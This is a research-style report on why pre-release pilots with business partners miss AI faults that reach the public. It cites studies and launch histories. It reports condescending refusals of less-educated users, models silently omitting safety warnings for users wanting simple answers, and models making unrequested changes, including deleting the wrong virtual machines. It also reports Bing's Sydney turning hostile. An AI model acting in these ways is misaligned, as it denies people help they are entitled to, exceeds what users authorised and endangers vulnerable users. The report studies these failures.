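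Partners and the public overlap more in who they are than in what they do with the model. An employee has an obvious reason not to discuss a failing marriage through an account that the employer manages. People do use Claude Code and the API for personal purposes, but some of the uses that grow at weekends are still technical, such as designing AI agents and automated trading. Both groups commonly use the model for writing, but an employee's technical document tests different things from a letter that a member of the public writes to an estranged brother.

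Most evidence of broad business use also comes from companies that have had the product for months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* covers the first 90 days, when analytics, engineering and IT staff account for a large share of use and programming is the top task among technical teams. A pilot that lasts a few days may end before anyone in sales or recruiting has tried the new model. The developer can ask the partner to include those staff from the first day.

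## How models treat less experienced and more vulnerable users

A pilot could match the public's tasks and languages and still give a misleading result, because the same model may do worse, or do more harm, with people who rarely take part in pilots. This could happen in three ways. Beginners may phrase a request so poorly that the model gets too little information to answer well. The model may give a worse answer to the same question if the conversation suggests that the person asking is uneducated or anxious. Or it may give everyone the same answer, which is harmless to most people but dangerous to a few.

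Each possibility needs a different test. Researchers have to watch beginners use the model to measure the effect of poorly phrased requests. They can find out whether a model treats people differently by keeping the question the same and changing only the information it has about the user. They need to know the user's circumstances to judge how much harm an answer could do.

### Beginners and the questions they ask

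The best evidence about beginners comes from medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial, led by Andrew Bean, with nearly 1,300 members of the public. They read medical scenarios written by doctors, then decided what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital. Some participants used a chatbot, while the rest used any other method they liked, which for most was a search engine.

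Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Participants who used search engines did better than chatbot users at identifying the condition, getting it right more than 40% of the time.

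Much of the gap came from what people typed. They often didn't know which details the model needed, and they gave details a few at a time. Two participants described the same case, a stroke with bleeding around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

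A doctor testing the model for a hospital would know that a sudden onset matters and would mention it. The trial had no group of doctors, so it doesn't show how much better professionals would have done. But the models' own scores indicate roughly how well they can do when someone supplies all the relevant facts, as an expert tester usually would.

Poor questions explain only part of the gap, because participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis and struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. They were acting out someone else's illness, and a real patient might take more care or be more frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Giving the models more medical knowledge would not have helped much, since they could already identify nearly all of the conditions.

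People who write in a second language face a related problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took writing requests that real users had made in Chinese and had a model translate each into several English versions, from very poor to excellent. They gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they imitated weak organization and limited vocabulary. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's English, on a four-point scale, raised the answer's quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

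These effects are small, but a person whose English is weak in several respects would experience several of them at once. Some of the loss may come from the translations, because a bad translation can change what the user is asking for. People who checked 100 of the translations scored them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. Still, people who use a chatbot because their English is poor unfortunately get less help from it the worse their English is.

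Experience with chatbots seems to help too. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. The longer-standing users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, country and type of use.

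Practice could explain this, or the people who signed up early and stayed may always have been different. Either way, a developer who chooses experienced enthusiasts as testers will probably see the model succeed slightly more often than it would with newcomers. Longer-standing users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake.

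### Models that answer some people differently

A model may also give a worse answer to the same question because of who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) added a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, command of English and country. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

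On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's decline was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell most for non-native speakers with little education. Country mattered much less for well-educated people, although Claude did worse on both sets of questions when the person came from Iran.

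Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it wrote that the question seemed to be outside the person's "life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. A pilot could easily miss this behavior, because a lawyer or programmer would have little reason to describe themselves in a way that triggered it.

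The biographies were crude, however, and some were close to caricature. Few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling before asking a science question. All three models are now old. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found a similar pattern in several slightly newer Claude models, which were less accurate for people with a basic reading level than for those with an advanced one. But it also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied much less from person to person than those of two other Claude models.

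The closest thing to a replication on recent models, Cahyono's *Remembered as Brief* (2026), has more mixed results. With the help of AI models, Cahyono wrote 100 everyday questions, each with two or three facts that a good answer must include. In one, a person with an attached garage asks where to put a gasoline generator to keep it out of the rain, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Cahyono varied the information about the person in the model's memory and counted how often its answer left out at least one of the required facts.

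Identity alone made little difference. Cahyono tried telling each of the five models that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest increase in incomplete answers was 8 percentage points, for a second-language speaker using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and most of the others were too small to distinguish from chance. What the person seemed to want had a much larger effect:

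| Model | Incomplete answers, neutral memory | With "prefers short, simple answers" in memory | With "please keep it simple" in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |

When a model's memory included a preference for short answers, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. This makes the fault hard for a beginner to report. An expert would notice that an answer about generators left out the carbon monoxide warning, but someone who needed it would not.

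Three of the five models also left out more when the user was described as anxious and bad with numbers, without any request for brevity. In 78% of the cases where DeepSeek's memory included this description, its written reasoning included a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% with neutral memory. In one case, DeepSeek decided to avoid numbers with an anxious person who was about to buy a house near a river, and it didn't mention that flood insurance usually takes effect only after 30 days.

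Cahyono's results don't directly contradict those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who counted wrong answers to exam questions, while Cahyono counted missing facts in advice. Cahyono also cites two medical studies from 2026, which found that models gave less complete answers to laypeople than to physicians, and to people who knew little about health. A reasonable reading is that stating someone's education or background now has a small effect on most models, while signs that a person is anxious or wants a simple answer can still make the advice worse. Beginners are probably more likely than a partner's staff to ask for simple answers.

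All five models were inexpensive, and the only person who reviewed the questions was not an expert. It is also unclear how much harm the omissions would do. When Cahyono had another model plan next steps from the answers, its plans were hardly any worse, but that model could use its training to fill in gaps that a real beginner often couldn't.

### Why the same answer can be more harmful

Suppose a model suggests skipping breakfast to lose weight. This is unlikely to hurt a healthy office worker, but it could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin or has an eating disorder. A tester who tried the advice, or judged it by their own circumstances, might see nothing wrong with it.

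The earlier formula for the rate of problems among the public counts every occurrence equally. To estimate harm, a developer would also have to multiply by h(x), the average harm from one occurrence in context x:

harm among the public = Σ q(x) · r(x) · h(x)

If a fault occurs equally often for everyone but does ten times as much harm to one user in ten, those users suffer 53% of the total harm. A pilot without them could measure the fault's frequency accurately and still underestimate the total harm by almost half.

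In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields invented profiles of typical clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, poor health and nobody to turn to. An AI judge then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first without knowing who had asked and then with the client's profile.

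Without a profile of the user, the judge scored the answers at about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or rose slightly. A partner's well-paid employee who finds the advice sensible may therefore be right about it for people like themselves.

People could get safer advice by telling the model more about themselves, but the benefit was limited. Adding up to five personal details to each question raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Details that professionals considered important worked no better than those that ordinary users said they would mention, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

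The two-point drop is a rough estimate because no experts checked the AI judge's scores, and a judge that is given details of someone's debts and illnesses may score more cautiously whether or not the advice is bad. But the method would cost little to use in a pilot. A developer could have a judge, or preferably a professional, reassess the answers that partners received as if a more vulnerable person had asked.

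### Simulated users

Some harm develops over a whole conversation, so judging single answers against a user's profile can miss it. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play a vulnerable person and talk to a chatbot for up to ten rounds. Each simulated person had one of five conditions, such as depression, mania or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting support for a false belief or help with a risky plan. They ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning chatbot behavior.

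The researchers also simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, and these conversations drew significantly less concerning behavior. So even if a pilot partner's staff asked the model for reassurance or encouragement, they would probably see better behavior than a person with mania or psychosis would.

Concerning behavior also increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Often the behavior would have been kind to most people. For example, reassuring someone who is avoiding a situation they fear can make it easier for them to keep avoiding it. A tester who tries a few sensitive questions and reads the first replies would miss the increase, and so would a deployment simulation that stops after one reply.

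Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, apart from xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other model's in the original test.

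Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges. Their scores agreed only moderately with the AI judge's, but slightly better than with each other's. They found most of the simulated users believable. The main limitation is that the simulated users were trying to provoke bad behavior, so the scores can show which models and situations are riskier, but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

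### Rare conversations in a small pilot

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of active users show signs of serious distress in a typical week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this would be 1.2 million people.

The table compares this with a week-long pilot of 5,000 people. Pilot users are assumed to have such conversations a tenth as often as the public does. This figure is invented, but it seems plausible for people using employer-managed accounts.

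| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Expected in the pilot | Chance that the pilot has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.35 | 70% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.75 | 47% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.75 | 47% |

For a fault to appear, the model also has to handle the conversation badly. If it did so for one in ten users who show signs of suicidal planning, the pilot could expect 0.075 failures in a week, while the public would have about 120,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure, the developer would need about 200,000 testers for a week, and someone would have to notice it.

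OpenAI's percentages are rough estimates. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 1,000 would flag about 0.1% of users by mistake, more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in its method can greatly change the results. The experts it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. The estimates date from October 2025. If the 0.15% still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026, that would be 1.8 million people.

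The assumed tenth could be too low, because lawyers and programmers also have breakdowns, and a job at a large company doesn't protect anyone from mania. An engineer who has hardly slept for a week while building a grand new invention with a coding agent might be mistaken for an unusually dedicated tester. If pilot users had these conversations as often as the public, the developer could expect 7.5 people with signs of suicidal planning among 5,000, and the chance of having none would be less than 0.1%.

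A vulnerable person in a pilot helps the developer find a fault only if the vulnerability comes up in conversation. Someone who is suicidal may use the model to write code all day and mention it only at home, on a personal account. A coding agent could still do harm by encouraging a sleepless engineer, so business use isn't necessarily free of these problems. But even if suicidal planning came up as often in the pilot as it does among the public, and the model still failed one time in ten, the pilot would produce fewer than one such failure on average.

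### Children and teenagers

Business pilots usually include no minors, because a partner's testers are its employees. Because of this missing overlap, no weighting can make adult testers represent 14-year-olds.

The omission matters because teenagers use the same consumer apps as adults. The Australian Psychological Society mentions one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life. The allegation doesn't establish what the model did or how often it behaves that way, but a pilot of coding companies could hardly have provided evidence either way.

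Minors could be affected in all three ways described above. They may leave out facts that an adult would mention, including their age. A model that guesses their age may simplify its answer and drop a warning, as some models do for anxious adults. Advice that is reasonable for an adult, such as moving out after a family argument or trying a strict diet, may be much riskier for a child.

Tests with simulated adults don't settle these questions. Weilnhammer and colleagues defined their simulated users by condition and aim instead of age, and the healthy comparison group were all adults. A developer could add teenage profiles and ask teachers or pediatricians whether they are believable. It could also have experts reread ordinary answers as though a child had asked. Both would be easier than recruiting minors, who would need their parents' permission and might not mention trouble with their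 parents in an app they knew adults were monitoring.

### Specialist tests and the ethics of recruitment

The best defense of relying on partner pilots is that a developer can have specialists test for known risks, so it doesn't need to find people in crisis among its business customers. OpenAI did this for an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians. They wrote ideal replies, rated answers and helped produce deliberately difficult test conversations.

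On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated model gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, compared with 27% for OpenAI's August version of GPT-5. The rate rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail at them, so the August version's 73% failure rate on psychosis and mania overstates how often it failed ordinary users in distress. A pilot of 5,000 people would have been very unlikely to measure the difference between the two versions.

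OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, so neither was a standard test when it released GPT-5 in August. The risk had become clear from public use, including the strange emails of March 2025. A developer that depends on specialist tests still needs some way to learn about new problems that those tests don't cover.

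Pilots could recruit vulnerable people, but this raises serious ethical problems. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy, ethical constraints and the risk of harm all limit experiments with people who have mental health difficulties. A person in a manic or psychotic state may not be able to give meaningful consent. A developer who suspects that a model encourages delusions can't reasonably test it on people who have them.

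Li and colleagues used 516 published psychotherapy cases to build a patient simulator that represents how a person's thoughts, feelings and behavior affect each other. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5, although they found another simulator's patients more consistent. When the researchers used 42 simulated users to test three models in long conversations about delusions, GPT-4o did worst and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

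Li and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing simulated patient may still behave differently from a real one. The simulator is also based on people whose cases were published in a medical journal, who may not resemble someone who has never seen a therapist and talks only to a chatbot. The researchers recommend checking its results against role-play by experts and, where ethical, real conversations.

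Leaving vulnerable people out of a pilot protects them only until release, when some of them will use the model without a clinician or researcher watching. A developer could reduce the risk by consulting people who have recovered from a crisis, who can describe what they would have typed at the time and judge the replies without being in danger. It could also limit the first stage of a public release and have clinicians review conversations that its automated checks flag for signs of distress, instead of waiting for users to complain.

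## What testers look for and which oddities they tolerate

A fault can occur during a test and still go unreported, because the tester is checking something else or notices the fault and doesn't mind. Partners mostly check whether a model can do their hardest work. Some early users also tolerate faults that would annoy most people, or work around them so easily that they barely count them as faults.

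### Testing for an adoption decision

A business partner wants to know whether the new model can do work the old one couldn't, and whether to switch. Anthropic wrote that the four companies testing Claude Opus 4.6 shared an instinct: "throw your hardest problems at the model first". This is an efficient way to decide. If the model fails, the partner keeps the old one, and if it succeeds, engineers can start moving products over before launch day. Either way, more testing would take staff time and probably wouldn't change the decision.

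A model's behavior affects a tester's decision to adopt it only if the behavior is bad enough to outweigh the model's usefulness. A bank might turn down a model that lied to its customers. But if a model wrote much better code than its predecessor and flattered engineers slightly more, most software companies would adopt it, and their feedback might never mention the flattery.

The records that partners keep can have the same bias. Ben Hylak, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Raindrop, tested GPT-5 as an early-access partner. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, he describes a document called "intelligence frontiers", where his company notes each task a model fails at. Such a list helps testers find out what a new model can do that older ones couldn't, but it has no obvious place for recording unwanted behavior.

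Testers also tend to drop tasks once models can do them. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to GPT-5.5, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* that math and counting letters in words had become trivial for AI. This made each generation's progress harder to show, so he used a coding challenge. Testers who stop repeating old tasks can miss new faults that those tasks would reveal.

### A menu item at Shopify

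Paulo Arruda, a Shopify engineer, asked Opus 4.6 to move something from one page into another menu item and gave no other details. The model moved it and also created what he described to Anthropic as "a lot of details I didn't even know I wanted". He liked the unrequested additions and thought the model had anticipated his next request.

Suppose the model had done the same thing for the manager of a small online shop, who had given the same instruction for a live website on the evening before a sale. She would have to find out what else had changed and make sure that none of it had broken the checkout, and she might well report that the model had ignored her instruction. If the model had done the same for a contractor whose client had approved a single change, the contractor would have to undo all the others.

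Arruda's reaction was reasonable, because he was an experienced engineer who could judge the additions and his request was vague. Moving a menu item involves choices, such as where to put it and what to call it, so the job may have required some of the additions. Anthropic's account doesn't list the additions, so an outsider can't tell how far the model went beyond the request.

Ben Lafferty, who tested the same model at the same company, praised it for following instructions much better than before. Both engineers could be right, but a developer that read only their verdicts would learn that users liked the model both for doing what they asked and for doing more.

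GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, also went ahead without checking when it couldn't find the virtual machines it was supposed to delete and picked three others. Arruda's remark isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 would have deleted anything, but it does show how a partner could encounter mild overstepping and report it as a strength.

Arruda's comment says that the model made changes he hadn't requested and that he was glad of them. A developer could separate what the model did from whether testers liked it by asking every tester to list unrequested changes, welcome or not. It could then ask people in other settings, such as the shop manager, whether they would have wanted those changes.

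Early testers of GPT-5 described similar surprises. When Hylak asked for a painting app, the model added a color picker and several kinds of brush. Mollick asked for a tool to design brutalist buildings and kept telling the model to make it better. He writes in One Useful Thing that it added neon lights, moving cars and a way to save his work. When he asked for a startup idea in another test, he also got draft web pages and financial projections, which he found "impressive, a little unnerving".

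Neither man looked at his project's code, and neither had much reason to, since nobody depended on the painting app or the toy city. Unrequested work is most appealing in a demonstration like this, where an extra feature causes the user no problems.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Testing only hard problems can also hide mistakes on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that changed the names, wording or layout. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They asked each model every question six times.

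On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers estimated how often a model would get every question in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

The drop is large because small error rates compound. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, and its average chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries was 93.8%. If its failures on the four questions in a group were unrelated, its chance of getting the whole group right would be 0.938⁴, or about 77%. The actual figure was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. A tester who sees the model answer one version of a question correctly therefore learns little about whether it will answer a nearly identical one correctly.

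A partner that tests only its hardest problems could miss these lapses, partly because people are poor judges of which questions are easy for a model. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the kinds of question people did worst on. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects in pictures, where models were much weaker. The people and the final models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. But a tester who skips whatever looks easy will probably skip many of the questions the model is most likely to get wrong.

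Many partners would also have little reason to test visual perception, the weakest area, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A company that uses a model to write code or read contracts may rarely show it a photograph. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap between people and models on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96%, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong scores in reasoning and coding.

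Another reason is that a model needs to solve a hard problem only once to impress a tester. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly. A tester who tries 20 of them once each has a 54% chance of seeing no mistakes. A company that then asked the model 10,000 such questions a day would get about 300 wrong answers daily. Some would be hard to spot, because in 40% of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

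The exam exaggerates how often models fail everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, worse than the best models, and nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times in a row. So the results don't show that models are less reliable than people.

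Most of these mistakes are also failures of ability rather than behavior, but behavioral problems can be just as intermittent. A model might follow a user's instructions in three versions of a request and ignore them in the fourth, and a partner who tried only one version would probably miss the problem.

### Adoption theory

The idea that early users put up with more faults is much older than AI. The sociologist Everett Rogers grouped people by how soon they adopt something new. High Tech Strategies' *Diffusion of Innovations* lists the usual groups: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), late adopters (34%) and laggards (16%). Rogers set these percentages by dividing a bell curve at fixed distances from the average adoption time, so they define the groups and don't measure how people adopted any particular product.

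The consultant Geoffrey Moore applied the theory to technology companies in *Crossing the Chasm*. Big Idea Course's *The Chasm between Early Adopters and Early Majority* explains that he saw a particularly wide gap between early adopters, who will take a risk for a large benefit, and the early majority, who want a safe purchase and tend to follow others. Innovators are technology enthusiasts who tolerate glitches at first, according to Business Queensland's *Categories of customers*, a government guide that summarizes Moore's groups.

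Partners fit this description fairly well. They accept an unfinished model in return for a head start, and their engineers are used to software that breaks. If Moore is right, the public won't necessarily accept a fault just because partners didn't complain about it.

But Rogers and Moore were describing people who choose when to adopt a product. A cautious buyer can wait a year while the enthusiasts find the bugs and the company fixes them. When a company replaces the model in a consumer app, the most cautious users get it at about the same time as the enthusiasts, whether they want it or not. Any difference in tolerance then matters more, because the company hasn't had time to fix the problems that early users tolerated.

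Testers tolerate a fault only if they have encountered it and didn't much mind it. Those who never encountered it may, for example, have been using the model differently. The GPT-5 launch had examples of both.

### What early testers wrote about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. About two weeks earlier, it had invited Willison (2025) and four other developers to a preview event, and several other writers also had early access. The early reviewers were all pleased with the model, according to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*. Hylak called it the best coding model in the world. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025) that GPT-5 was the best learning tool he had.

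The public's reaction was much worse, but early testers had already published some of the same complaints. Many users objected that ChatGPT now chose a model for them and seemed to send their questions to weaker ones. Mollick had described this problem in his review. When he asked for a drawing of an otter using a laptop on a plane, ChatGPT treated the request as easy about two-thirds of the time and produced a much worse picture.

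Mollick still gave GPT-5 a warm review, partly because he could avoid the problem. He told the model to think hard, or picked the stronger version, GPT-5 Thinking, which subscribers could select. Matt Shumer, another early tester, wrote on shumer.dev that he used Thinking almost exclusively, although he considered the automatic mode right for most users. This is close to what Moore's theory predicts. The fault caused these testers little trouble because they knew a way around it, whereas a free user might not have known there was a better model to ask for.

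After GPT-5 launched, people shared screenshots of its factual errors, such as a map that labeled Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and a wrong answer to the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, Quartz reported. Dan Shipper, an early tester who runs the media company Every, had already warned that the model sometimes made things up about a photographed page of a novel unless he told it to think longer.

Willison wrote in *GPT-5* (2025) that he had not seen a single hallucination in two weeks of daily use. He did publish another kind of mistake, a price table that the model had sorted wrongly. After readers objected, he agreed that an experienced user like him instinctively avoids the prompts most likely to produce hallucinations, such as asking for academic citations from a model that can't search the web. His skill had kept him from encountering hallucinations, so he had none to tolerate.

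Early testers disagreed about GPT-5's writing. Hylak thought it was worse than GPT-4.5's and perhaps even GPT-4o's, while Cowen found it much better than that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Hylak also guessed that most non-developers would take a few months to appreciate GPT-5. Some fiction writers agreed with Hylak's criticism of the writing. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases one writer who had valued GPT-4o's critiques and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it hadn't.

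### The removal of GPT-4o

People objected most loudly to losing GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5. It had come out 451 days earlier, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and had been ChatGPT's default for much of that time. Some people had built their work around it, and others thought of it as a friend.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August. About 27% expressed some emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many users also objected to losing their choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts and used a protest hashtag, so they help explain why people protested but can't be used to estimate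 how many users agreed.

None of the launch reviews by Willison, Hylak and Mollick warned about this. Willison had been using GPT-5 for two weeks, but he was surprised that OpenAI retired the old models on launch day. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), he quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for roleplay and emotional nuance, and comments, "Emotional nuance is not a characteristic I would know how to test!" He used ChatGPT mainly for research, coding and drawing pelicans.

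Business users had less to lose when OpenAI pulled GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison pointed out that the old models remained available through the API, so a partner that had built its product on GPT-4o could keep using it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI already gave enterprise customers a predictable schedule for major changes, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*. OpenAI had therefore protected the customers most like its partners from the change that upset other users.

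Better information about the public might not have been enough either. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to its models for about a year but had still underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic. If the paper is right, a pilot that tested GPT-5's warmth could have found no loss of empathy and still failed to predict the protest from people who felt that OpenAI had taken away a friend.

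OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and retired it again in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to a PCMag report in APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*. That suggests few people still preferred it, though free users could no longer choose it and some people may have stopped using ChatGPT.

The testers may not have had quite the same model as the public. Theo Browne, another of the five developers at the preview event, was accused of being a shill after he praised GPT-5. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he replied that the released version was different from the one he had tested. If he was right, testers' tolerance doesn't explain all of the gap between early reviews and public complaints.

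### Apple's notification summaries

In January 2025, Apple suspended a feature that used AI to summarize news notifications, because some of the summaries were false. Developers had been able to try the feature for months before its public release. This may be another case of early users tolerating a fault, but the evidence is not strong enough to be sure.

Early versions of the iOS 18.1 beta summarized notifications only from Apple's Messages and Mail apps. On August 28, 2024, Apple extended the feature to all apps and warned that summaries might vary in accuracy, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024). A 9to5Mac writer who was using the beta said the summaries had made notifications far more helpful, and mentioned news headlines among the things the feature could summarize.

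The public release followed in October, according to Thurrott's *Apple Plans to Make its AI-Powered Notification Summaries More Transparent*. In December, major news organizations noticed several mistaken headlines, according to Gadget Hacks. The following month, Apple turned off news summaries in a beta of its next update, and it later brought them back in another beta with a prominent warning in red.

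Beta testers therefore knew that summaries could be inaccurate, and at least one of them liked the feature anyway. But the coverage of the beta doesn't describe anyone who saw a false news alert and tolerated it. Kowatek's *iOS 18.3 beta disables news notification summaries after high-stakes errors* comes closest. It says its writers saw many inaccurate or strange summaries while testing iOS 18.1, but not whether they were using the beta or the finished version.

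Errors in AI summaries could seem harmless to testers because a garbled summary of a group chat is usually just funny, and the reader can open the chat to see what people really said. A false alert about a war or a murder can mislead anyone who doesn't open the article and damage the news organization whose story it misrepresents. A beta that collected only users' opinions would have missed that organization's complaint.

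### What enthusiasts notice

Enthusiasts can also be better than the public at finding faults, because they go looking for them. Hylak starts with very short questions, such as asking a model what it wants in four words, to get a sense of its personality. He often asks the same question three to five times to see how much the answers vary. If a fault appears in one reply in ten, asking five times instead of once raises the chance of seeing it from 10% to 41%. Mollick must have repeated his otter request several times to learn that ChatGPT treated it as easy about two-thirds of the time. Most people who got the worse drawing would have had no reason to suspect that the same request could produce a better one.

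Enthusiasts also spend longer with a model. Mollick asked for many rounds of changes to his toy city, which gave errors more chances to appear. When they did, he pasted the error messages back for GPT-5 to fix. Willison used GPT-5 as his main model for two weeks. A member of the public who asks for one recipe might never see a fault that appears only after an hour of work.

Researchers can use what enthusiasts publish. Kelly and colleagues began Humanity's First Exam by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. It's unclear how many of them were enthusiasts, but people who test a new model on riddles and share the results are behaving like enthusiasts, whatever their job. A developer could get some of the same benefit before release by inviting such people into a pilot and encouraging them to repeat easy questions.

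Early-access testers will post more about faults that are easy to show. A map with a made-up name for Oklahoma makes a good screenshot, but advice about running a generator looks like any other short, helpful answer even if it doesn't mention carbon monoxide.

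## How incentives and confidentiality limit what gets reported

A tester who notices a fault and cares about it still has to tell someone, and the report has to reach people who can fix it. Contracts and partners' own interests can interfere with both steps. Reports can also get lost because nobody at the company understands them or passes them on.

### Microsoft's tests of Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited number of people access to a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users were publishing bizarre and hostile replies from the chatbot. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for an earlier chatbot that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

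At least two people had already complained about Sydney on a Microsoft support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a November 23, 2022, post in which a user named Deepa Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

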